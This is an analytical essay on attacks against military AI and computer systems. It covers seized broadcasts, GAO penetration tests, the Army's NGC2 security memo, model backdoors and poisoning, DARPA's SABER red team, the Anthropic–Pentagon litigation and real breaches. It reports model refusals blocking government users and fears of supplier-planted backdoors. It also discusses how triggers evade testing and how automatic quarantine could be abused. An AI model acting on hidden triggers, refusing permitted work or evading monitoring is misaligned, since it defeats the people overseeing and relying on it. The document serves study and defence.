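On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the Ukrainian broadcaster Ukraine 24. They ran a false surrender message in the ticker of its live programme, and its website carried a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The imitation was poor, with a head that didn't fit the body. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was coming, and Zelensky posted a genuine video denying it on the day it appeared. There is no public evidence that any unit surrendered because of it.

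In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, a hacktivist group called AnonGhost exploited a flaw in an unofficial Israeli app that relays rocket warnings. According to the security company Group-IB, the hackers sent some users false alerts, including one about a nuclear bomb. Real rockets were falling at the time, which made the false alerts more believable, and even users who weren't fooled had reason to doubt later warnings.

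Hackers took a different approach in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, when they interrupted the satellite signal of Iranian state television with footage of women's protests and a call to take to the streets. They reached the broadcaster's audience without posing as the broadcaster or using its authority, and viewers could tell at once that someone had hacked the channel.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people believed the messages in Ukraine or Israel. The clearest figure for the effect of a seized channel comes from the stock market in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. Part of the fall may have come from trading programs that react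 to headlines, rather than from people who believed the report.

Corrections don't always come so fast. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent the state's phones a warning of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. People have to act on a missile warning before they can check it, so alert systems are unusually valuable to a deceiver. Soldiers who receive a surrender order have more time to ask an officer whether it is genuine.

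### What a hijacked military AI would add

Propagandists can already do a lot with public AI models. Meier (2025) notes in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* that image generators let them make a picture to fit a message by typing a description, and produce pictures in very large numbers. Propagandists no longer have to reuse old photographs, which can give a fake away. Control of a military system might also give them authority, inside information and timing, which a public model can't supply.

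Authority is the most obvious of these, but a military AI rarely addresses the public directly. An attacker is more likely to reach the public through a press officer who uses a compromised assistant to summarise field reports. If the summary contains a false casualty figure and the officer signs a release that repeats it, the force has issued a false statement that it can't dismiss as a forgery, and a later correction may look like a cover-up.

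A lie is harder to deny when it is mixed with real inside information. An attacker who has copied a thousand real targeting records could publish them with one forgery added, perhaps a record that appears to show commanders knew a building was a school. To rebut the forgery convincingly, the military might have to confirm that the other records are real. The attacker needs only read access, so this attack is closer to theft than to control of the model.

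An attacker with read access who sees a strike being prepared can also make false footage of its aftermath in advance and release it within minutes of the strike, before the force has worked out what happened.

A sceptic would reply that none of the seized channels was a military AI. The attackers needed a television ticker, a flawed app, a satellite signal and a password, all of which are probably easier to get than control of a targeting system. A propagandist can also gain authority without hacking anything. Meier describes how the Soviet Union spread the story that the US Army had created AIDS. It planted the story in an Indian newspaper in 1983, two East German biologists supported it with a hoax publication in 1986, and a CBS broadcast brought it to American viewers in 1987. Each outlet made the story look more credible and its origin harder to trace. The same process can be much faster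 on social media.

An attacker who deceives the public also risks losing access to the system, because once a false message appears, the force will look for the intrusion and try to close it. A state that can read an enemy's targeting system would usually gain more by secretly reading it for another year.

Hijacking a military AI is an expensive way to deceive the public, whom propagandists can already reach for almost nothing. It makes sense mainly when a few hours of confusion could decide something important. The case for hijacking is much stronger when the target is the force itself, because a public model can produce a convincing fake map but can't put it on a commander's screen.

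### Aims over three days and over months

Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, describe what an attacker might want from deception at different speeds. In their fictional case study, an allied task force is supporting Norland, a country whose government is negotiating an agreement on military bases. An adversary called Red wants to stop the agreement.

Red's fast campaign lasts 72 hours and begins with a real but ambiguous logistics incident. The task force and the Norland government have to decide whether to pause convoys, impose curfews, blame someone publicly and keep the agreement on schedule. Red floods them with conflicting and emotional claims. It gains if they take longer to establish the facts, argue again over settled assumptions, or halt a convoy for no good reason, even if they don't believe any particular story.

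The slow campaign runs for weeks or months. Red tries to reduce trust in Norland's institutions and the allied presence, divide the population into hostile camps, and make unofficial sources seem more credible than official ones. The two campaigns reinforce each other, because official corrections work more slowly on people who have already stopped trusting officials.

Red wins in the scenario only because Rushing and colleagues wrote it that way. They say that they used no operational data and that their signs of success, such as slower decisions, are illustrations. Red also wins without hijacking any AI, using fake accounts, friendly local outlets and coordinated reposting instead, which supports the sceptic's point about the public.

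A hijacked system would make the biggest difference inside the task force's headquarters during the 72 hours. In the scenario, staff can check rumours from social media against incident reports and their own command logs. If Red could alter the map or the assistant that summarises those reports, the staff would be checking one false source against another. They might quickly and confidently reach the wrong decision. Measures of delay, which Rushing and colleagues propose as one way to detect such an attack, would then show nothing unusual.

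In the public campaign, Red's fast and slow approaches conflict. A false announcement through an official channel works only while people still trust that channel, and they trust it less once they learn the announcement was false. That loss of trust helps the slow approach. But if Red has already spent months teaching Norlanders to ignore official messages, it will gain little by seizing the channel that carries them.

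## Security tests and official reviews of military systems

In the Norland scenario, Red gains the most by getting inside the task force's own headquarters systems. Armed forces employ teams of testers to find out how hard that would be. The fullest public account of what such teams found is an October 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The report covers computerised weapons in general rather than AI.

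GAO based its findings on interviews with officials and reports from military test teams, rather than its own tests. The teams had attacked weapons in the later stages of development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major programme tested in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, flaws an enemy could use to stop the weapon from doing its job.

### An hour to get in, a day to take over

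In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. The test teams mostly used simple methods. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four levels, from "nascent" ones, who use only publicly available knowledge, to "advanced" ones, who can run complex operations for years. The tests that GAO reviewed generally imitated attackers at the lower levels, up to "moderate".

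One test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. Another weapon gave ordinary users fewer privileges than administrators, which is good practice, but it sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password.

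Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders" (people with physical access but no account, such as a visitor touring a warship).

Once inside, the testers could often read data and issue commands. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. Another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. If a recognition model had been sending its results to those terminals, the team that controlled them could presumably have changed what the operators saw.

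The operators' failure to notice the attacks is the more worrying result for anyone defending an AI system. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When a team rebooted a system to simulate an attack on its availability, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no clear reason. An attacker can therefore degrade an unreliable system in ways that operators mistake for ordinary faults. In another test, the alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems recorded the intrusion in logs that nobody read.

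Programmes didn't always fix the flaws that testers found. One weapon programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and a new test team used the unfixed ones to take control of the weapon. Officials blamed contractor error. Even diligent programmes could be slow to install patches, because a patch that causes trouble in an email system could be catastrophic in a missile. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months.

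### Why programmes doubted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons nobody had tested. They pointed to lists of security controls they had installed. Others questioned whether their bad test results were realistic, because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from the National Security Agency and the test organisations dismissed this complaint. They said that a real enemy isn't limited by a tester's deadline or budget, and that the extra information and access partly make up for those limits.

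Both sides had a point, because they had different enemies in mind. The testers' head start makes the results a poor guide to what a small criminal gang could do. But the tests also understate what a state could do, because they were short. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. A Pentagon test official similarly considered the nine-second password a useless measure of security, because an enemy with years to work hardly cares whether a password takes hours or days to break.

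The tests also excluded some routes of attack. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. Another team couldn't use classified networks as a way in. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts and generally did not cover industrial control equipment. So even if a team had found no easy way in during the time available, that would not have shown that the system was secure.

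These tests are strong evidence that outsiders could have broken into many American weapons of the period, but not that any enemy did. The weapons were still in development, so their programmes had a chance to fix the flaws before soldiers received them. The testers' behaviour also reveals little about an enemy's aims, because testers can openly prove they have control, as with the joke about quarters, while a spy would try to hide it.

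Secrecy makes it hard to judge what has changed. GAO illustrated its account with a fictitious weapon for classification reasons and didn't link the test results to named systems, so readers can't tell which flaws remained when the weapons entered service or whether any of these weapons now carries an AI model. The missing results could mean either that flaws remain unrepaired or that the defences are effective, because the Pentagon has reason to hide both.

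### The Army's command prototype

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is a more recent case that does involve AI. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, working with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, said it had a prototype running in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, warned in an internal memo that it should count as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* quotes the main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure.

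Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Chiulli concluded that the likelihood of an enemy gaining lasting, undetectable access justified the rating.

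The three faults make one another worse. An intruder can get in through a flaw in one application, reach everything else because there are no internal barriers, and leave no record because the logs are missing. On this evidence, the prototype was in one respect worse than the older weapons in GAO's review, several of which had recorded the intrusions.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true but doesn't cover the rest of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. Security reviews are meant to do that, and finding serious flaws in a prototype is much better than finding them in a war. But the Army was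 already trying out the system with live ammunition, and soldiers used it to fire 26 howitzer missions in an exercise that Anduril described on 30 September.

The memo was a review of the system's design and code, not a simulated attack. It doesn't show that an intruder could have ordered one of those guns to fire. A howitzer has a human crew, and being able to open an application doesn't give someone the authority to use it. An intruder who could read everything might still have learned where the guns were and what they were about to fire at.

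By August 2026 the Army was giving a much more confident account. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes the Army testing a system of more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in a staged battle in the Mojave Desert. Officials said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that scanning continues while soldiers use it. The Army had turned away vendors who couldn't meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had done its own assessments over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers.

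During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. Axios doesn't report what they found. The quarantine is the most encouraging detail, because warnings in GAO's cases had usually led to no action. But an attacker could exploit automatic quarantine by making a healthy application look suspicious, so that the defenders' own tools shut it off, perhaps in the middle of a battle.

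These measures mainly address the complaint about unverified software. It is unclear from the officials' account whether the system now limits each user to the data that person needs, or whether it logs what users do, though Anduril said in 2025 that it had dealt with the memo's concerns. The officials also have an interest in the programme, for which the Army has requested $4 billion in fiscal 2027. An independent test would be better evidence than either the memo or the tour.

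### Testing for a tampered model

A code scan looks for flaws in software and won't find a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered how the Air Force could test AI against attack. The committee still put ordinary hacking first. Most attacks on an AI system need access to its data, model, software or output, and attackers usually get it through a conventional security flaw. A weak password, like the one GAO reported was guessed in nine seconds, therefore matters as much for an AI system as for a missile.

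Even perfect network security wouldn't stop an enemy from using camouflage and decoys. If the Air Force retrains a model on recorded sensor data, camouflage and decoys can also corrupt that training.

Backdoors are the hardest to test for. The committee called it "intractable" to try every possible trigger. For example, if the trigger is a painted square divided into a six-by-six grid of black or white cells, there are 2³⁶ possible patterns, or about 69 billion. Testing each one on 100 images, at 1,000 images a second, would take nearly 220 years, and that covers only one size of square in two colours. Testers can search more efficiently, since a backdoored model may also react to patterns close to its trigger, but attackers can choose from many triggers other than painted squares.

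The committee recommended making poisoning difficult and monitoring the model in use for drops in performance. Testers check the monitor by planting a backdoor of their own and seeing whether the monitor detects it. The committee proposed this monitoring for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. It would be less effective against a backdoor that hides only a few chosen tanks. To counter that kind of backdoor, the Air Force has to rely more on controlling who can access the training data and on attack teams that think of the trigger before an attacker does.

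A Pentagon directive from January 2023, quoted by the National Academies, tells the Pentagon's test office to evaluate whether autonomous weapons have met testing standards in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". To do this, the office needs people who know how to attack AI in the field, and they have been scarce.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the SABER programme to create such a team. According to DARPA, researchers had demonstrated poisoning, evasion and model theft only in simulations or under controlled physical conditions, not in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remained "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said the least explored question was how an enemy might combine different methods to cause real harm.

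SABER's design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the targets include a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, so attackers have to consider several sensors at once. A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a colour camera may not hide its engine's heat from a thermal camera, so a successful attack here would be more significant than one against a single camera. DARPA also plans to combine specialists in the team. It told applicants that a group skilled only in hacking would be competitive, because other groups could supply skills such as making deceptive physical objects.

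The attackers will receive different amounts of information about their targets, so that DARPA can measure how much each level of access helps. If those with little information do nearly as well as those with a lot, officials could no longer dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the testers had help. That could settle part of the old argument between testers and programme offices. RAND's experiment with small images suggested that limited information may be enough, but this may not hold for a moving vehicle with two kinds of sensor. DARPA wrote these documents to explain the programme and recruit teams, so they contain plans but no results.

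### What a supplier can do to a model it has sold

Testers usually assume the attacker is an outsider, but a supplier already has access to the model. In 2026, the question of what a supplier could do with that access went to court.

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with versions of its Claude model under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop these limits. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. One of the two laws he used defines such a risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

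Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had given the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic replied with a sworn account of how it delivers its models. The table compares the two positions as set out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

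| Supposed power of the supplier | The Pentagon's position | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off during an operation | "Reasonably likely" on 17 March, absent from a second declaration a week later | It has no access to a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed it |
| Changing the model's behaviour in use | The same | A deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't alter it or see what users ask it |
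| Letting the model drift | It could degrade as Anthropic adds data | It can't change on its own |
| Supplying a poisoned new version | The main argument by the summer | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it |

The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence on live control, and its lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern". This makes technical sense, because a model on a closed network is a file held by someone other than the supplier. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, however, the supplier can switch it off or replace it at any time.

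The risk of a poisoned new version is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's main answer was that the Pentagon and its partners test the model by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its responses with those of earlier models and people. Such tests should catch a general loss of ability, but they are much less likely to catch a backdoor with a secret trigger, for the reasons the National Academies gave. They could also miss a backdoor planted by a foreign spy who had got into Anthropic's training systems without the company's knowledge.

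However, this argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so trust was the only difference. Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the Pentagon had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, and that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The email is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as an unacceptable threat, although a government can distrust a supplier and still need its product.

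The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in a separate case under the other law, ruling two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also took seriously the danger that "overly constrained" models could shut down and make operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

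This fear applies even without a remote switch, because a supplier trains a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals stay in the weights even on the most isolated network. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In one known case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

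For a commander, an unexpected refusal can do as much damage as sabotage. But refusals are easier to find in advance than sabotage that depends on an unknown trigger, because testers can give the model the kind of work it will have to do and see what it refuses. The majority's concern about refusals is therefore a good reason to test a model thoroughly or choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a saboteur.

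Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

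Replacing Anthropic with another supplier would not solve the Pentagon's problem, whatever the judges decide about the company, because the Pentagon can't fully inspect the new supplier's model either. It has more protection when it holds the model's weights itself. It can then test a new version for as long as it likes, run it beside the old one on the same tasks, and keep the old one if the differences look wrong, though none of this helps if the old version was already poisoned.

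## Recorded breaches, captures and diversions

In a few cases, outsiders got into a military system or something close to one, and part of what they did there is public. There is no report that they accessed or altered a trained AI model, so the cases are better evidence of what attackers want than of how they would handle AI.

### Drone video in Iraq

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that Shiite fighters in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones. The drones sent the video without encryption, and the fighters picked it up with a commercial program that cost about $26. American troops found recordings on a captured fighter's laptop in 2008 and many more hours of video on other laptops in 2009.

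The fighters could only watch the drones' video. Pentagon officials said that nobody had taken control of a drone or interfered with a flight, and no contrary evidence has appeared. The video could have shown the fighters which roads and houses the Americans were watching, but no public account links a recording to a particular escape or ambush.

In 2010 Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, said that intercepted Israeli drone video had helped the group prepare a 1997 ambush at Ansariya that killed 12 Israeli soldiers. He showed footage to support the claim, but he also had an obvious interest in making Hezbollah look capable.

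The United States had known about the weakness since its operations in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local opponents wouldn't know how to exploit it. Repairs were slow, and in 2012 Wired reported that at most half of the Predator and Reaper drones fully encrypted their video. At the time, people rather than recognition models watched most of that video. Today an enemy with the same recordings could also use them to train or test its own model.

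### The captured RQ-170

In early December 2011 Iranian forces recovered an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone, near Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border. American officials first said they had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, then acknowledged that it belonged to the CIA. Iran refused President Obama's request to return it. How the drone came down is still disputed.

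Iran said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the drone and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian forces had jammed the drone's control signals, forcing it onto autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals that made it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

American aeronautical engineers objected that GPS was not the RQ-170's main navigation sensor. The drone relied on inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own measured movements and uses no outside signal that an attacker could forge. A good inertial system drifts by roughly 2 km an hour, or about 10 km over a five-hour flight. If a false GPS signal had placed the drone in Afghanistan when it was 225 km inside Iran, the error would have been more than 20 times the expected drift, and a simple comparison of the two systems should have exposed it.

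That objection is strong but not decisive. Designers often use satellite navigation to correct inertial drift, in which case the two systems aren't fully independent, and outsiders don't know how the RQ-170 combined them. For the engineer's account to be true, the drone would also have had to accept an unencrypted civilian GPS signal, because nobody can forge a valid military one without the key.

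The aircraft's condition doesn't settle the question either. It looked almost intact on Iranian television. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, thought this ruled out an engine or navigation failure and left two possible causes, an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. Some American officials said the drone had broken into three pieces, which Iran had put back together for the cameras.

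Iran's use of the captured RQ-170 is better documented than the capture itself. In May 2014 state television showed a supposed copy, which people familiar with the design dismissed as a model that couldn't fly. Iran announced a test flight that November and in 2016 presented a similar-looking drone, the Saegheh, that could reportedly carry four bombs. Israel shot down a Saegheh in February 2018, and an Israeli air force general called it quite advanced. Iran also said it had extracted all of the RQ-170's data, and in 2013 released video it said came from the drone. American officials had doubted that Iran could recover much.

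Whether Iran hijacked the RQ-170 drone or found it, the lasting gain was the stolen technology. Iran took years to copy the airframe, and the copy was inexact. Stolen model weights would be quicker to use because a copied file is identical to the original. There is no sign that a trained model helped fly the RQ-170.

### Drones that came down in the wrong country

Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam and spoof satellite navigation. A spoofer doesn't control the drone's software, only where the drone calculates that it is. Suppose a false signal puts a drone 50 km north of its true position. If it has no other way to find its target, it will come down 50 km south of it. More generally, a drone aimed at T whose position is wrong by e will arrive at

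T − e

A defender who wants to protect the drone's target, T, needs only a large error in any direction. To bring the drone down on a chosen place C, the defender needs an error of exactly T − C, and so has to know where the drone was going. Degrading the drone's navigation is therefore far easier than redirecting it, though both may look like a "diverted" drone from the ground.

On 26 November 2024, Ukraine's air force said that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. The air force reported that it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, roughly half the total, probably because of electronic warfare. Another five had flown towards Belarus.

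Drones came down in third countries in 2025 as well. In August one crashed in a field in southern Estonia, and Estonian security officials thought it was a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had pushed off course. In September about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. The Polish government called this deliberate, while Belarus said the drones had lost their way because of jamming. Electronic interference does cause such incidents, but states can also use it as an excuse.

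Such incidents became much more common in 2026. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 km inside Latvia, and damaged four empty oil tanks. Nobody was hurt. Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had been "deliberately diverting" the drones. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls his statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic.

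Sybiha's statement is weak evidence that Russia diverted the drones, because he was speaking for the country whose drones had just hit an ally and had reason to blame Russia. By October Ukraine was more cautious. After a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car, its foreign ministry said only that Russian electronic warfare may have redirected it, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026).

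Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones into Estonian airspace on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He also counted six drones that fell on Estonian territory, one of which hit a power plant's chimney. He said the possible causes included mistakes by the people who set the routes, technical faults, and Russian air defences, whether electronic or physical. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and the recovered parts provided no evidence that it had.

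Herem also said that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonia, and most of those left within minutes. We would expect such a small share if Russia was mainly trying to make the drones miss and a few happened to drift across the border, but Russia could still have steered some of them deliberately. The entries came in clusters, but this does little to identify the cause, because interference and a shared routing mistake would each affect several drones on the same night.

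Individual flight paths are just as ambiguous. On 1 September one drone headed for the Estonian city of Narva but turned back towards Russia before reaching the border, and half an hour later another crossed into southeastern Estonia. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) gives no cause for either. On 11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One warning that night covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Herem had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia that night.

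Russia benefits from these crashes, though that doesn't prove it planned where they happened. They strain Ukraine's relations with its neighbours and make Moscow's own story seem more plausible. In July a Russian deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, told state media that the Baltic countries were enabling Ukrainian attacks on Russia (Sputnik's *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026)).

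None of the accounts mentions interference with an AI model. In the Rēzekne strike, drones that Ukraine had sent towards Russia hit oil tanks in Latvia. Ukraine often attacks Russian oil facilities, and a drone with a model trained to recognise oil tanks might hit tanks in Latvia after losing its way. No report says that these drones carried such a model, and it may have been a coincidence that they hit oil tanks. A drone that navigates by matching its camera's view to stored images would resist false satellite signals, but an enemy could try to deceive its vision model instead.

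### Ukraine's grid in October 2022

On 10 October 2022 Russia fired more than 80 missiles at cities and infrastructure across Ukraine. The same day Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, cut power at Ukrainian substations by using the grid's own control software to open circuit breakers remotely. The owner had installed this function, so Sandworm did not need to break the system.

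Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the attack and reported in November 2023 that the hackers may have had access to the control system for up to three months and had the means of attack ready as much as three weeks in advance. It thought they might have waited for a particular moment. Two days after the power cut, the hackers wiped data from the utility's office computers, perhaps to destroy evidence.

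The power cut and its coincidence with the missile strikes are well established. It is reasonable to infer that they were planned together, but Mandiant had no Russian orders to confirm this. It also did not publish how many people lost power, so outsiders cannot judge how much the hackers added to the effect of the missiles. They may have added little. Sandworm also lost its access as a result of the attack, which makes sense only if Russia valued an outage that day more than the option of causing one later.

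In *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, Pleasants (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, treats the attack as a template for attacks on military AI. Pleasants argues that hackers could study an AI system's logic, embed themselves in the layer that manages it and make it work against its owner. Pleasants also writes that the grid operators' screens showed "nothing obviously wrong" during the attack, but cites no evidence for this.

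The comparison works well for the software around a model but less well for the model itself. If an AI agent is allowed to reroute supplies, an intruder with the right account could order it to do so, much as Sandworm ordered the breakers to open. But an attacker who alters a model's weights or inputs can't be sure what it will do in a new situation, whereas a command to open a breaker has the same effect every time. The grid attack involved no AI, and Pleasants names no case in which anyone has used the method on a military AI system.

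### The Cloud One breach

Of these systems, Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, is the most like those that armed forces use to run AI. It began in 2017 and combines services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2024 its staff celebrated their 150th application, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*.

On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five anonymous sources, that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). One source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the platform's management layer, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory the hackers could have checked which aircraft were ready to fly or followed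 the movement of spare parts, but the source didn't know whether they had.

One of the platform's applications collates air defence radar and other data from across North America. Another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations, and others handle personnel records, pay, maintenance and supplies. Even without seeing any classified plans, an intruder who could read all of this would know a good deal about what the Air Force could do in the coming week.

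The break-in went undetected for roughly seven to ten months, though it isn't known whether the hackers were active for all of that time. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), dates the break-in to early 2026. Reuters' sources said that staff discovered it during an upgrade, about a month before Reuters' report. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's software chief until 2021, thinks that detection should take minutes, and said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) that the service "had no way to even track the incident properly". He isn't neutral, having long criticised the Air Force for not keeping up with his security requirements, but the long delay supports his criticism.

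The Air Force will not discuss the security or operational status of particular systems. A single anonymous person told the Associated Press that the breach was a minor nuisance, that it affected no mission-critical or classified systems, and that the Pentagon's cyber defenders had dealt with the threat. The White House's National Security Council is nevertheless involved in the investigation.

The two accounts are compatible if the hackers reached only an unclassified part of the platform, or if the Air Force doesn't count the applications they could reach as "mission critical". The breach could still do harm in either case, because personnel and logistics data are valuable to an adversary, as Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DefenseScoop. Rajic also asked how well the military protects its classified systems if this one was so easy to enter. That concern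 is a good reason to check the classified systems, but it isn't evidence that anyone has broken into them.

Most of the known damage came from the response, so even an attacker who only wanted to steal data would have degraded the platform by getting caught. Three sources said that the Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One. It also blocked updates to applications already there, so staff couldn't install fixes for a new batch of serious flaws that software companies were disclosing at the time. Some users lost their administrator rights.

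Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken anything. Whether they tampered with the applications is at least as important, because the control plane can be used to change applications as well as read them. None of the three news reports mentions whether investigators have compared the applications with clean copies, and none mentions an AI model on the affected part of the platform. Chaillan and Rajic both doubted that the hackers had needed AI to get in.

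It is unclear which contractor was responsible for the platform when the hackers got in. Reuters reports that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, while DefenseScoop gives the date as May, apparently May 2026. If DefenseScoop is right, SAIC was still in charge at the time of the breach.

### What the attackers were after

The table sorts the cases by the objective that best fits the evidence.

| Objective | Case | Established | Disputed or unknown |
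|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Drone video in Iraq | Fighters recorded many hours of video | Whether it helped them to fight |
| Theft | RQ-170 | Iran had the aircraft and built similar ones | How it came down, and how much data Iran recovered |
| Degradation | Ukraine's grid | Sandworm cut power through the control software | The size of the outage, and how far Russia planned it with the missile strikes |
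| Degradation, possibly redirection | Drones in the Baltic states | Ukrainian drones came down in countries that Ukraine wasn't attacking | Whether Russia caused this, and whether it chose where they fell |
| Unknown | Cloud One | According to anonymous sources, hackers reached the control plane | Who they were, what they wanted, and whether they stole or changed anything |

Most recorded cases involve theft or degradation. The evidence for redirection is much weaker because it depends on claims by governments with something to gain. Iran wanted credit for capturing an American drone, while the United States had reason to attribute the loss to a malfunction rather than a hijacking. Ukraine wanted to avoid blame for hitting friendly countries. Sandworm did command the grid's equipment, but it did so to cause an outage.

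Five well-known cases can't show how common each outcome is, and a different selection would give a different mix. Including seized broadcasts would add cases of deception, while including hacked cameras and captured biometric devices would add more cases of theft.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider taking over an AI model in military use. One likely reason is that attackers haven't needed to. An unencrypted link, false navigation signals, a control program and a software flaw were enough in these cases, and none of them requires knowledge of machine learning. Armed forces have also only recently begun using AI on a large scale, so there have been fewer chances to attack it and fewer still for an attack to become public.

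### Why the public record is lopsided

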